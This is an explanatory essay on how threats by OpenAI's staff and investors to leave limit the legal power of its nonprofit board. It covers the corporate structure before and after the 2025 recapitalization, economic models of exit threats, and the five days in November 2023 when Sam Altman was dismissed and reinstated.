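# Employee and investor exit threats as a limit on the OpenAI board's power

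## The board's legal powers and the parties who can leave

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and a nonprofit board still has the legal right to choose who runs it. On 17 November 2023, that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Although no court or shareholder vote had overruled it, the board took him back within five days, after nearly all of the staff had signed a letter saying that they might leave.

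The directors had formal control, meaning the legal right to appoint and remove directors and, through them, the chief executive. The staff responded with an exit threat, a stated or implied intention to withdraw labour, money or compute (the computing capacity a lab uses to train and run its models) unless a decision changes. Formal control is fairly easy to determine from corporate documents, though OpenAI has two sets of them because it rebuilt its corporate structure in October 2025. The strength of an exit threat is harder to judge because it depends on who supplies what and where else they could take it.

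### The structure in November 2023

OpenAI, Inc., a charity with no shareholders, was at the top of the corporate structure. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under it to raise the money its models required. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, in exchange for a share of future profits capped at 100 times its initial investment. Microsoft did not get a seat on the nonprofit's board.

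The subsidiary was called a "capped-profit" company because investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above it. The nonprofit's ordinary stake was about 2%, according to 2023 reporting cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by advocacy lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring. Control therefore depended almost not at all on ownership. In November 2023, Sherwood News traced the company's structure and found that the same board ultimately controlled both the nonprofit and the for-profit entities. The subsidiary's operating agreement also put the charitable mission above commercial interests, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in a May 2025 letter.

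Investors had little recourse. Fortune (2023) reviewed investment materials from earlier that year and found nothing equivalent to a "key man" clause, which gives investors some remedy if a named executive leaves.

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors. At OpenAI the directors elected each other. The nonprofit attached its bylaws of January 2016 to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, and under them the directors are the corporation's only members, and only members can elect a director. They can also remove one at any time, with or without cause. (The certificate of incorporation in the same filing has a line to the effect that the corporation has no members, which fits badly with the bylaws, but neither document gives anyone outside the board a vote.)

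The procedure explains how a board could remove a chief executive without warning. A majority of the directors, acting as members, can remove a colleague by signing a written consent, with no meeting or prior notice. Decisions of the board itself require either a meeting with at least 48 hours' notice or the written consent of every director. The chief executive is an officer who serves at the board's pleasure. If he is also a director, a majority could therefore remove him and any allies from the board first and then, as the only directors left, consent unanimously to remove him as an officer. OpenAI had six directors in November 2023, including Altman, so four were enough. This reading is based on the 2016 text and assumes that the board had not amended those clauses in the meantime.

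The law firm Foley (2024) notes that Delaware, where OpenAI, Inc. is incorporated, applies largely the same corporate law to nonprofits as to businesses. This law includes a duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty to the corporation. A court can use these duties to examine how a board reached a decision, but they do not give staff or investors a veto over it.

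### The structure since October 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization that replaced capped profit rights with ordinary shares. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns.

OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with charitable projects and no control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to change it. OpenAI considered special voting rights for the nonprofit partly as a possible defence against a hostile bid by Elon Musk, according to *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025).

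The Foundation now appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, the Class N share, which is separate from its economic stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) conclude in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell every ordinary share it owns and still control the board.

Two heavily overlapping legal texts set out the arrangement: the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI, Inc. and the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October 2025, and Delaware's Statement of No Objection, issued the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the Statement's conditions. Both texts give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint Group directors. They also give it the power to remove those directors, but neither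 describes that power as "sole".

OpenAI's *Our structure* mentions only the Foundation's power to appoint all Group directors and replace them at any time. Citing the Group's certificate of incorporation, Not For Private Gain explains that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove directors, though stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Both statements are true, but the Foundation has tighter control over appointing directors than over removing them.

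The California memorandum also protects the Class N share against erosion. As long as the Foundation holds it, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its charter that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that votes on directors (with exceptions for a Class B common stock)
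- amend the charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the Class N stock altogether. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September 2026 that the Foundation still held the stock and that nobody had amended the Group's charter.

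When deciding safety and security issues, Group directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

Dismissing the chief executive now takes an extra step. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors did it themselves. Today the Foundation appoints the Group's directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Dismissal may also require a larger vote. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire CEO Sam Altman* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's summary of court documents, it takes two-thirds of the Group directors who are not employees, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to suffice. The analysis came from an interested party, David Schizer, a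 Columbia law professor and Elon Musk's expert witness in his lawsuit against Altman.

If the rule is as reported, the number of votes needed for a dismissal depends on how many directors are not employees. When the recapitalization closed, six Group directors were not employees, so four votes would have been enough, the same number as in November 2023. OpenAI added two directors to both boards in July 2026. With eight non-employee directors, a dismissal would take six votes, and three directors could block it.

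The Foundation has the legal power to get round such a minority by replacing Group directors, but most of its own directors also sit on the Group board. At the closing, the only exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano became another Foundation-only director in September 2026. Not For Private Gain argue that if the shared directors end up loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means nothing. That may be too strong, since these directors still owe a legal duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation. Still, the overlap means that the Foundation is not a separate body of outsiders overseeing the company's board.

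### Who owns the company

The recapitalization greatly increased the Foundation's economic stake and turned Microsoft, staff and other investors into ordinary stockholders.

| Holder | At the recapitalization, October 2025 | After the 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | about 27% | 23.3% |
| Current and former staff, and other investors | 47% | 54.2% |

The October 2025 figures come from OpenAI. The later ones come from Wikipedia and need more caution. The two sets are consistent, since the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes both shrink by roughly the same proportion, as they would if the company had issued new shares equal to about 13.5% of the enlarged total and neither had bought any. But someone could have produced the later figures by making exactly that calculation. The Foundation's stake has gained value even though its percentage has fallen.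 It was worth about $130 billion at the closing, and Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

If votes follow ownership, stockholders seeking the two-thirds majority to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes would have needed about 90% of all the other shares in October 2025, and would need about 86% on the later figures. If Microsoft sided with the Foundation, the rest could not reach two-thirds. The Foundation would also fill any seat that the stockholders emptied. Although investors now have votes, trying to outvote the board is therefore still not a promising route for an unhappy investor.

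### Who can withdraw what

Employees can resign, taking with them any unwritten knowledge of how to build the next model. This becomes a problem for the board when many might leave together. What they would give up by leaving depends largely on their equity.

Until the recapitalization, OpenAI staff held profit participation units (PPUs) instead of shares. A PPU was a capped claim on the company's future profits, so a decision that damaged its prospects also reduced employees' wealth.

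Vesting is the schedule on which granted equity becomes the employee's to keep after leaving. Anyone who departs early loses the unvested remainder.

A tender offer is an organised sale in which employees of a private company can sell some of their equity to investors or to the company. Because this equity has no public market, a tender offer may be an employee's main chance to turn it into cash.

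Executives can withdraw more than other staff can. A chief executive who leaves may take colleagues along, and investors and suppliers who dealt with that person more than with the board may lose confidence in the company. In 2023 the board had dismissed the chief executive, so the directors had already accepted the loss of his work, but not the loss of everyone who might follow him.

Microsoft could withdraw computing capacity or decline to expand it, as far as its contracts allowed. In November 2023, Fortune described OpenAI as "entirely dependent" on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models. Unlike an ordinary supplier, Microsoft could also employ the people who left. At the later recapitalization, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing (Fortune, 2025), and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure cloud services. Other suppliers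 can now withhold capacity too, though each matters less if OpenAI can turn to another. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until artificial general intelligence is verified, whichever comes sooner, so it would not lose everything in a quarrel with OpenAI.

Past investors are in a weaker position than the size of their investments suggests, because leaving does not get their money back. They can sue, complain in public or try to sell their stakes, and since October 2025 they can vote. The only money they can withhold is future investment, which investors who have never put money in can withhold too.

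Those prospective investors can decline to invest or attach conditions to their money. In late 2024, a group of them put in $6.6 billion on terms that would have turned the funding into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company. According to Mint, SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the recapitalization. Buyers of public shares may soon join these investors, as OpenAI has filed initial paperwork for a stock market listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will survive a listing.

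None of the California memorandum's 28 paragraphs requires an engineer to keep working at the company, a supplier to extend a contract or an investor to join the next funding round. The Foundation's directors can act entirely within their rights and still see employees, suppliers and investors leave in response, which may limit the board's ability to use those rights.

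## How a threat to leave limits a legal power

A company can own computers, patents and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but not the people who build its models. Moore (1991), in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets*, calls human capital "inalienable", meaning that nobody can buy or sell it. A board therefore controls employees indirectly, through the things they need to do their jobs. Economists have worked out in some detail when this control is strong and when it fails.

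### What a board gets from owning the assets

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset solely as the right to exclude other people from it. The owner of a machine, for example, decides who may work on it. This puts an employer in a stronger position than a customer. An employer can dismiss one worker and keep the machine and the other workers, while a customer who dislikes one person at a supplier can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Workers who need the machine also have a reason to please its owner, because they will have to bargain with the owner for access.

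In November 2023, OpenAI's directors tried to exclude Sam Altman and keep the rest of the staff. When the staff threatened to follow him out, the directors still had the right to exclude him, but they could no longer do so without losing the team too, just as a customer who drops a supplier loses access to everyone who works there.

Hart and Moore illustrate the owner's position with a luxury yacht. It would cost the chef 100 to learn a cuisine that a rich passenger values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to share the 240 with both the skipper and the passenger. An equal split leaves him 80, so he doesn't learn it. If the passenger owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and drops out of the bargain. The chef then gets 120, so he learns the cuisine.

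The arithmetic assumes there are no other yachts nearby, so the skill is worthless anywhere else. Hart and Moore make this assumption for simplicity and note that such a skill would usually be partly transferable. An AI researcher does have other places to work. If a rival lab has similar chips and will pay nearly as much for her skills, she loses little if the board denies her access to its machines.

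An asset's value may also depend on a particular person. Hart and Moore call someone indispensable to an asset if, without that person, the asset adds nothing to the return on other people's skills. They conclude that an indispensable person should own the asset. If everyone is indispensable to every asset, it makes no difference who owns what, and a board could hold title to the whole company without gaining any influence from it.

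They regard that as an extreme case. They suggest that a project more often has a "key group" of especially skilled or knowledgeable people, and can do without a few of them but not without half. They recommend that the key group control the asset by majority vote, as partners do. OpenAI's employees had no such vote, though nearly all of them signed a letter that came close to being one.

Hart and Moore ask which owners would give people the best incentive to invest in their skills. By that standard, and with a technical proviso, nobody who is replaceable and has no investment to make should have control. A charity's independent directors nearly fit that description. But OpenAI put a charity in control so that the mission would come before profit, and an arrangement can serve that purpose even if it fails Hart and Moore's test. Their result is more useful for showing where the pressure on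 such a board comes from. The people who create most of the value would often do better under a deal that left the directors out.

One objection is that the model explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Holmstrom's *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1999) notes that modern firms own nearly all the productive assets they use, and employees rarely own any. His explanation is that control over assets brings control over the contracts that concern them. This gives a board somewhat more power than the yacht example suggests. An engineer who leaves OpenAI can take her knowledge of how to train a model, but OpenAI keeps its contracts for computing capacity.

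*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) puts less weight on ownership. It argues that firms also give people power by regulating their access to critical resources, and that access can work better than ownership because the power it gives depends more on making the right investment. After two years with access to a lab's training systems, an engineer may know things about them that few other people know. She owns no more of the company's equipment than before, but the company now needs her knowledge. She can withdraw it by leaving, and the board's power to cancel her login doesn't let it recover what she learned.

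A board should therefore gain power as its staff become easier to replace. Rajan, in *The Corporation in Finance*, makes a similar argument about investors. An entrepreneur starts by building something unusual, which is hard to finance because it depends on particular people. Outside financiers get real control rights only once the firm has standardised enough that its people, including the entrepreneur, can be replaced. A charity's directors have the same difficulty with a young lab whose methods exist mainly in its researchers' heads.

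### The right to decide and control over the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). One of their examples is a board of directors and its management.

In their model, the gap between the two comes from who has information. A superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be worse. Suppose she has a 40% chance of finding out and he has a 50% chance. She then makes the decision 40% of the time, and he in effect makes it 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5). In the remaining 30%, neither knows enough and no project goes ahead.

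This describes a board's ordinary business quite well. It is less useful for explaining a walkout, because the basic model leaves out quitting. The superior never chooses a project that leaves the subordinate worse off than having no project. Aghion and Tirole note that resignation enters the model naturally once the superior's preferred choice can impose a substantial loss on the subordinate. Dismissing a chief executive whom the staff regard as essential to the company, and so to their equity, is such a choice.

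They also consider a superior who lets a subordinate go ahead and can stop him later, but loses something by doing so. She intervenes only when she would gain more than she would lose, and otherwise approves what he has done. Their examples include the impeachment of a president. An exit threat fits this version of the model well, since the board keeps its right to intervene but would lose more by using it.

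Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with little time investigates less and is more likely to approve what the subordinate proposes. A letter threatening resignations by a deadline leaves directors little time to find out how many signatories would actually leave, or to look for replacements.

Aghion and Tirole quote an older definition of authority from the economist Herbert Simon. A boss has authority when the worker lets the boss choose what the worker will do, and the worker allows this only within an "area of acceptance". An employee who considers a decision outside that area can refuse it or leave. A board can handle one such employee as a staffing problem, but it may not be able to manage if several hundred refuse or leave at once.

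### From leaving to threatening to leave

In 1978, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the standard account of hold-up, in which either party to a relationship can demand better terms by threatening to leave after both have invested in it. The problem arises because the investments are worth much less outside the relationship and no contract can settle in advance how to divide every future gain. As Hart and Moore summarise this work, one remedy is to bring both sides into a single firm. A buyer can do this by buying the supplier's factory if that is the source of the supplier's bargaining power, but the remedy doesn't work for engineers, who are already inside the firm and still own their skills.

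Hold-up can work in both directions. A lab that has committed billions of dollars to computing capacity needs people who can use it, but those people may have unvested equity, which gives the board some leverage over them.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline. People can leave (exit), or they can complain and press for change from within (voice). Voice has more influence when the speaker could go elsewhere. Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice time to work, although a member who could never leave has little to bargain with. A letter of conditional resignation is a form of voice that gets its influence from the threat of exit. Hirschman viewed the boycott similarly, since boycotters leave temporarily and promise to return if the policy changes.

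Albert Hirschman treated exit as mostly free unless loyalty held someone back. That is more realistic for a shopper changing brands than for an employee with equity and a mortgage. When leaving would hurt the employee financially, the board has a reason to doubt the threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling considered why anyone should believe a threat that would hurt the person who carries it out. He argued that people can make such threats believable by giving up some of their freedom to back down, for instance by publicly staking their reputation on the threat.

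### When the board gives way

A simple model shows how these ideas fit together. It is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. Let B be the value to the board of keeping its decision, p the probability that the staff carry out their threat, and L(q) the loss if a share q of them leaves. The board holds out only if

B > p·L(q)

The ceiling is the loss at which the expected damage from a walkout equals the value of keeping the decision. Suppose that keeping the decision is worth $10 billion to the board. If the directors think there is a 50% chance that the staff will leave, they can hold out against a loss of up to $20 billion, but at 90% the ceiling falls to about $11 billion. A more believable threat therefore lowers the ceiling, even if a walkout would do the same damage.

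L(q) extends an idea from Hart and Moore, who describe a dispensable worker as one whose absence causes a fixed loss because the replacement is less skilled. The loss from a mass departure is probably not the sum of many such losses. A lab might replace the first few people who leave with little difficulty, then stop functioning once half of a key group had gone. The loss also depends on who leaves, since the people with the best offers elsewhere are often the hardest for the lab to do without.

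The inequality assumes that the threat is carried out either in full or not at all, but a letter threatening the departure of nearly everyone could end with only a fifth leaving. A careful board would estimate the loss for each possible outcome and weight it by its probability. If giving way once would lead to another letter, the board would also lose some of its power over later decisions, so B, the value of standing firm, should include avoiding that loss.

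A board also votes, so each director has a separate B. If a bare majority supports a decision, the least committed member of that majority sets the ceiling, because staff who want a reversal need to persuade or frighten only that director. Aghion and Tirole observe that when several superiors decide together, a subordinate may be able to play them off against each other.

### When an employee leaves

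The probability p depends on the staff, and each of them has a calculation of their own. Let E be the value of an employee's equity if everyone stays. If a share q of colleagues leaves, the company is worth less, and the model assumes that the equity falls in proportion, to E(1 − q). Leaving brings a job offer worth M, less a moving cost c. The employee does better by leaving if

M − c > E(1 − q)

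which rearranges to

q > 1 − (M − c)/E

The right-hand side is the tipping share. For an employee with $5 million in equity, an outside offer of $4 million and a moving cost of $0.5 million, leaving is worth $3.5 million, or 70% of the equity, so the tipping share is 30%.

| Share of colleagues expected to leave | Value of staying ($ million) | Value of leaving ($ million) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
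| 0% | 5.0 | 3.5 | Stay |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.5 | Stay |
| 30% | 3.5 | 3.5 | Equal |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 | Leave |
| 90% | 0.5 | 3.5 | Leave |

Each extra $500,000 in the outside offer lowers the tipping share by ten percentage points. An offer of $5 million equals the paper value of the equity, but the tipping share is still 10% because the employee bears the cost of moving. At $5.5 million the offer also covers that cost (M − c ≥ E), and the tipping share falls to zero. Employees then don't need to guess what others will do, because leaving is at least as good as staying even for someone who leaves alone.

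The board's decision can change the tipping share. If dismissing the chief executive cuts the equity at stake from $5 million to $4 million before anyone has resigned, the share falls from 30% to 12.5%. A retention grant that raised the equity at stake to $7 million would increase the share to 50%, provided that leavers lose all of it. The model assumes this throughout, though real employees keep whatever has vested.

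Outside offers may also fall if hundreds of people look for work in the same week. Suppose they fall as fast as the equity does, so that leaving is worth 3.5 − 5q million dollars and staying is worth 5 − 5q, where q is the share of staff who leave. Staying is then better by $1.5 million however many people go. An employer that promises to hire everyone on the same terms removes this protection for the board. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 was dangerous to the board partly for this reason, apart from the pay.

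The assumption that equity falls in a straight line as key staff leave is crude. If a lab could lose up to half of its key group without harm but would collapse if it lost more, its equity would keep its full value until half had left and then become worthless. The tipping share would be half of the key group, and a moderate change in the outside offer would not change it.

### Why a public list of names matters

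With a tipping share of 30%, the employee's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do, which makes this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, in which nobody gains by switching alone. If everyone stays, a lone leaver exchanges $5 million for $3.5 million. If everyone leaves, a lone stayer has worthless equity and has turned down $3.5 million. The two choices are equally good when exactly 30% leave, but a slight change in expectations then pushes people towards all staying or all leaving.

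Every employee in the example is $1.5 million worse off if they all leave than if they all stay. The walkout can happen anyway, because it can make sense for each person to leave if they expect the others to. A threat to leave can therefore succeed even if few people want to carry it out. If the board gives way, the staff keep both their jobs and their equity, which may be all that most of them wanted. But the directors can't assume that employees who would rather stay will do so if the board refuses.

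Information about colleagues therefore matters a great deal. An angry employee who believes she is alone will stay. A confidential survey showing that nine in ten of her colleagues felt the same way would inform management but not her. A public list of signatures shows each employee who else has signed, and each knows that everyone else can see the same names. Game theorists call such information common knowledge, and it can change behaviour even when nobody's opinion has changed.

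A sceptical director could reply that a signature is weak evidence that someone will leave. A signatory gives up nothing at the time of signing, and someone with no intention of leaving has a good reason to sign if she thinks the letter will work. Others may sign because a missing name is conspicuous once nearly everyone else has signed.

This is a fair objection, but the model suggests that a nearly unanimous letter can be a serious threat even if most of the people who signed it are bluffing. If 90% of the staff sign and the tipping share is 30%, employees only have to believe that a third of the signatories will follow through. If half the staff sign, they have to believe that 60% will.

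Schelling also noticed that people who need to coordinate without instructions tend to settle on whatever option stands out, because each expects the others to notice it too. A date and a named employer with open jobs would give employees such an option. Without them, even employees who all wanted to leave might resign in different weeks for different companies, and the first to leave could not be sure that anyone would follow.

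Real employees also differ in their offers and equity, and so in their tipping shares. Suppose 10% of the staff would leave whatever the others did, another 20% would leave once 10% had gone, and the rest would leave once 30% had gone. The first group's departure would trigger the second's, bringing the total to 30%, and then everyone else would leave. If the second group were 15% of the staff instead of 20%, departures would stop at 25%, too few to trigger the rest.

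A difference of five people in every hundred decides whether the lab survives. Nobody on either side is likely to know the numbers that precisely, so p is a matter of judgement. If the board refuses and waits, the staff's resolve might fade as people notice everyone still at their desks, or a few early resignations might set off the rest.

### What a mission-driven board stands to lose

The board does not have to measure the terms of its inequality in money. A charity's directors may value the mission above the company's survival. If B is larger than the loss from the departure of the entire staff, no threat to leave can change the board's decision, because the staff are threatening to take away something the directors are prepared to lose.

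Whether directors can reason this way depends on where the departing staff go. Suppose a board dismisses a chief executive because it thinks the lab is moving too fast. If the staff then retire, return to universities or scatter among many companies, the work slows down. The board might count that as a benefit, which would make L(q) negative. But if the staff regroup under the same executive at a rival with plenty of computing capacity, the work may continue at nearly the same pace without the board having any say in it, which would defeat the purpose of the dismissal.

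The simple inequality misses this because it assumes that the board gets the full value of its decision whether or not the staff go. Let B′ be what the decision is worth after a walkout. The board then holds out only if

(1 − p)·B + p·B′ > p·L(q)

Suppose B and L(q) are both 10, in arbitrary units of benefit to the mission, and p is 80%. If the leavers scatter and the decision keeps its full value, B′ is also 10. The left side is then 10, the right side is 8, and the board holds out. If the leavers regroup at a rival and B′ falls to 2, the left side drops to 3.6 and the board gives way, even though the number of leavers and the probability of a walkout are unchanged.

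B′ can also be negative, if the directors think it would be worse for the same people to work without a charity's oversight than under the chief executive the board dismissed. With B′ at −5, the left side is −2, and the board gives way even if it places no value on the company (L(q) = 0). This kind of threat can therefore work even on directors who would accept the end of the company for the sake of the mission.

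A rival might struggle to rebuild the lab. Teams lose people and time in a move, and those who leave have no automatic right to take model weights or confidential research with them. These problems are smaller when the company offering the jobs already has rights to the lab's research and runs the data centres the lab uses, as Microsoft did. An offer from such a company lowers the share of staff who must commit to leaving before the rest will follow, and it reduces what the board would gain by standing firm.

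## The five days in November 2023

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the board did it. He says in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got one when several directors left in quick succession, each for their own reasons.

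Sutskever gave this testimony on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, which came before a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The suit brought out private messages and sworn accounts of a weekend that outsiders had known about mostly through leaks. Many of the witnesses had interests to protect. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers. Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, a defendant. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, has since co-founded another AI company. The messages they wrote at the time are generally better evidence than their explanations years later.

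### The dismissal

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever secretly discussed with three other directors whether Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were fit to run the company, according to Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026). The three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. At their request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

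Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he hadn't checked her accounts with the other people they involved, and that he didn't know of any director who had. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Altman of the decision by video call at about noon the next day and removed Brockman from the board shortly afterwards. In their public statement, they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example.

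Brockman resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor also resigned. The four were a small part of a company of 770, but three of them worked in research, and all four had left without setting conditions.

Sutskever hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. If the other directors agreed with him, the board assumed when it made its decision that there would be no serious exit threat.

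### A weekend of bargaining

The executive team met the board and told it that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be contrary to the company's mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied, in blunter terms, that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

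Toner's reply made some sense as a way to resist an exit threat, but the executives passed it on, and the staff cited it in their letter as a charge against the board. In the letter, quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, they also wrote that the leadership team had proposed that the directors resign in favour of a "qualified board".

Altman meanwhile turned his San Francisco house into what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to the New Yorker investigation quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the blogger thezvi. The investigation also describes a tense call in which the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him saying, "I can't change my personality."

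The investors had no votes, so they lobbied. Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital wanted Altman back, as reportedly did two other investment firms, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global. Investors also drew up a list of possible replacement directors, which reportedly included Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive.

By Saturday 18 November, according to press reports, the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but then missed a deadline for doing so. They were also looking for alternatives. Sutskever recalled a board call that weekend in which Toner described a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He did not know which side had approached the other. A call with Anthropic's leadership followed, and it began with "excitement", as Drew also reports in *An OpenAI Founder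 Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Anthropic then raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. According to press reports from 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to negotiate, which may be a description of how that call ended.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. By then Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive two days earlier, was using the position to rehire Altman. She texted Altman that D'Angelo knew this.

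Field describes 78 messages between Murati and Altman over 14 hours, which show that the argument had moved from whether Altman should return to who would sit on the next board. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that his proposal didn't work and that they needed to start on a "plan b".

The talks then collapsed. Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she answered, "Directionally very bad." She wrote that the directors had explained their reasons to her and wanted a new chief executive that night. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, had reportedly turned down the job. The directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

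During the same exchange, Altman asked if it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati told him it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". So the letter was part of the negotiation before the public saw it, and Altman had a say in its timing. This suggests that the revolt was not purely spontaneous, though it doesn't show that the signatures were insincere.

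### Microsoft's offer and the staff's letter

Late Sunday night, Altman and Brockman agreed to lead a new AI research unit at Microsoft. Nadella testified that Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them and much of OpenAI's staff within 24 hours, according to The American Bazaar. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he told the jury he wanted to stop them from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

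Microsoft then offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, though it didn't particularly want to hire 770 people. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, Nadella feared that they would leave en masse and that this would hurt both companies, and on the Monday Microsoft signalled that it wouldn't oppose Altman's return to his old job.

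The letter became public that Monday, 20 November. As quoted by The Guardian, it says that the signatories "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, wording that did not commit anyone to leaving. Two sentences later, it says more firmly that they *will* take this step "imminently" unless all the directors resign, the board appoints two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman get their jobs back, but it gives no date. The letter also says that Microsoft had promised positions for all OpenAI employees, but it mentions no promise about pay or equity.

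The published numbers of signatories differ mainly because people kept signing. An early report, Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, gave the number as nearly 500 out of "over 700" employees. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*, a source told Reuters that about 500 had signed, apart from Murati, Sutskever and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. By early evening in New York, more than 700 of 770 had signed, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). An updated version of *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gives more than 730.

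By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other accounts give 745, and Field gives more than 750 "within days". These later figures are all about 97% of the staff. The early figures are less precise than they look because the staff total also changed. Five hundred signatures are 71% of 700 employees but 65% of 770.

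Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, who had signed the dismissal four days earlier, also signed the letter and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions". Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning. He asked whether it was "for real this time", and she thought it was because Sutskever had signed the letter.

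She also asked Nadella for a public statement that would hold the team together, so that researchers didn't go to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind or Musk at xAI. Salesforce was also recruiting OpenAI's staff. A walkout could therefore have scattered some of them among competitors even though Microsoft's offer was open to everyone, so Altman's side had its own reasons to settle quickly.

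### The share sale

OpenAI was about to let staff sell some of their profit participation units in a tender offer led by Thrive that valued the company at $86 billion. Earlier tender offers under Altman had tripled its valuation. For many employees, this would have been their first or largest chance to profit from that increase, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Suppose a hypothetical employee held units worth $3 million at the new price. If the valuation had dropped back to a third, her units would have been worth $1 million on paper. If the buyers had walked away, she might not have been able to sell them at all, at least for a while. Microsoft could replace her salary fairly easily, but it couldn't make Thrive buy her units.

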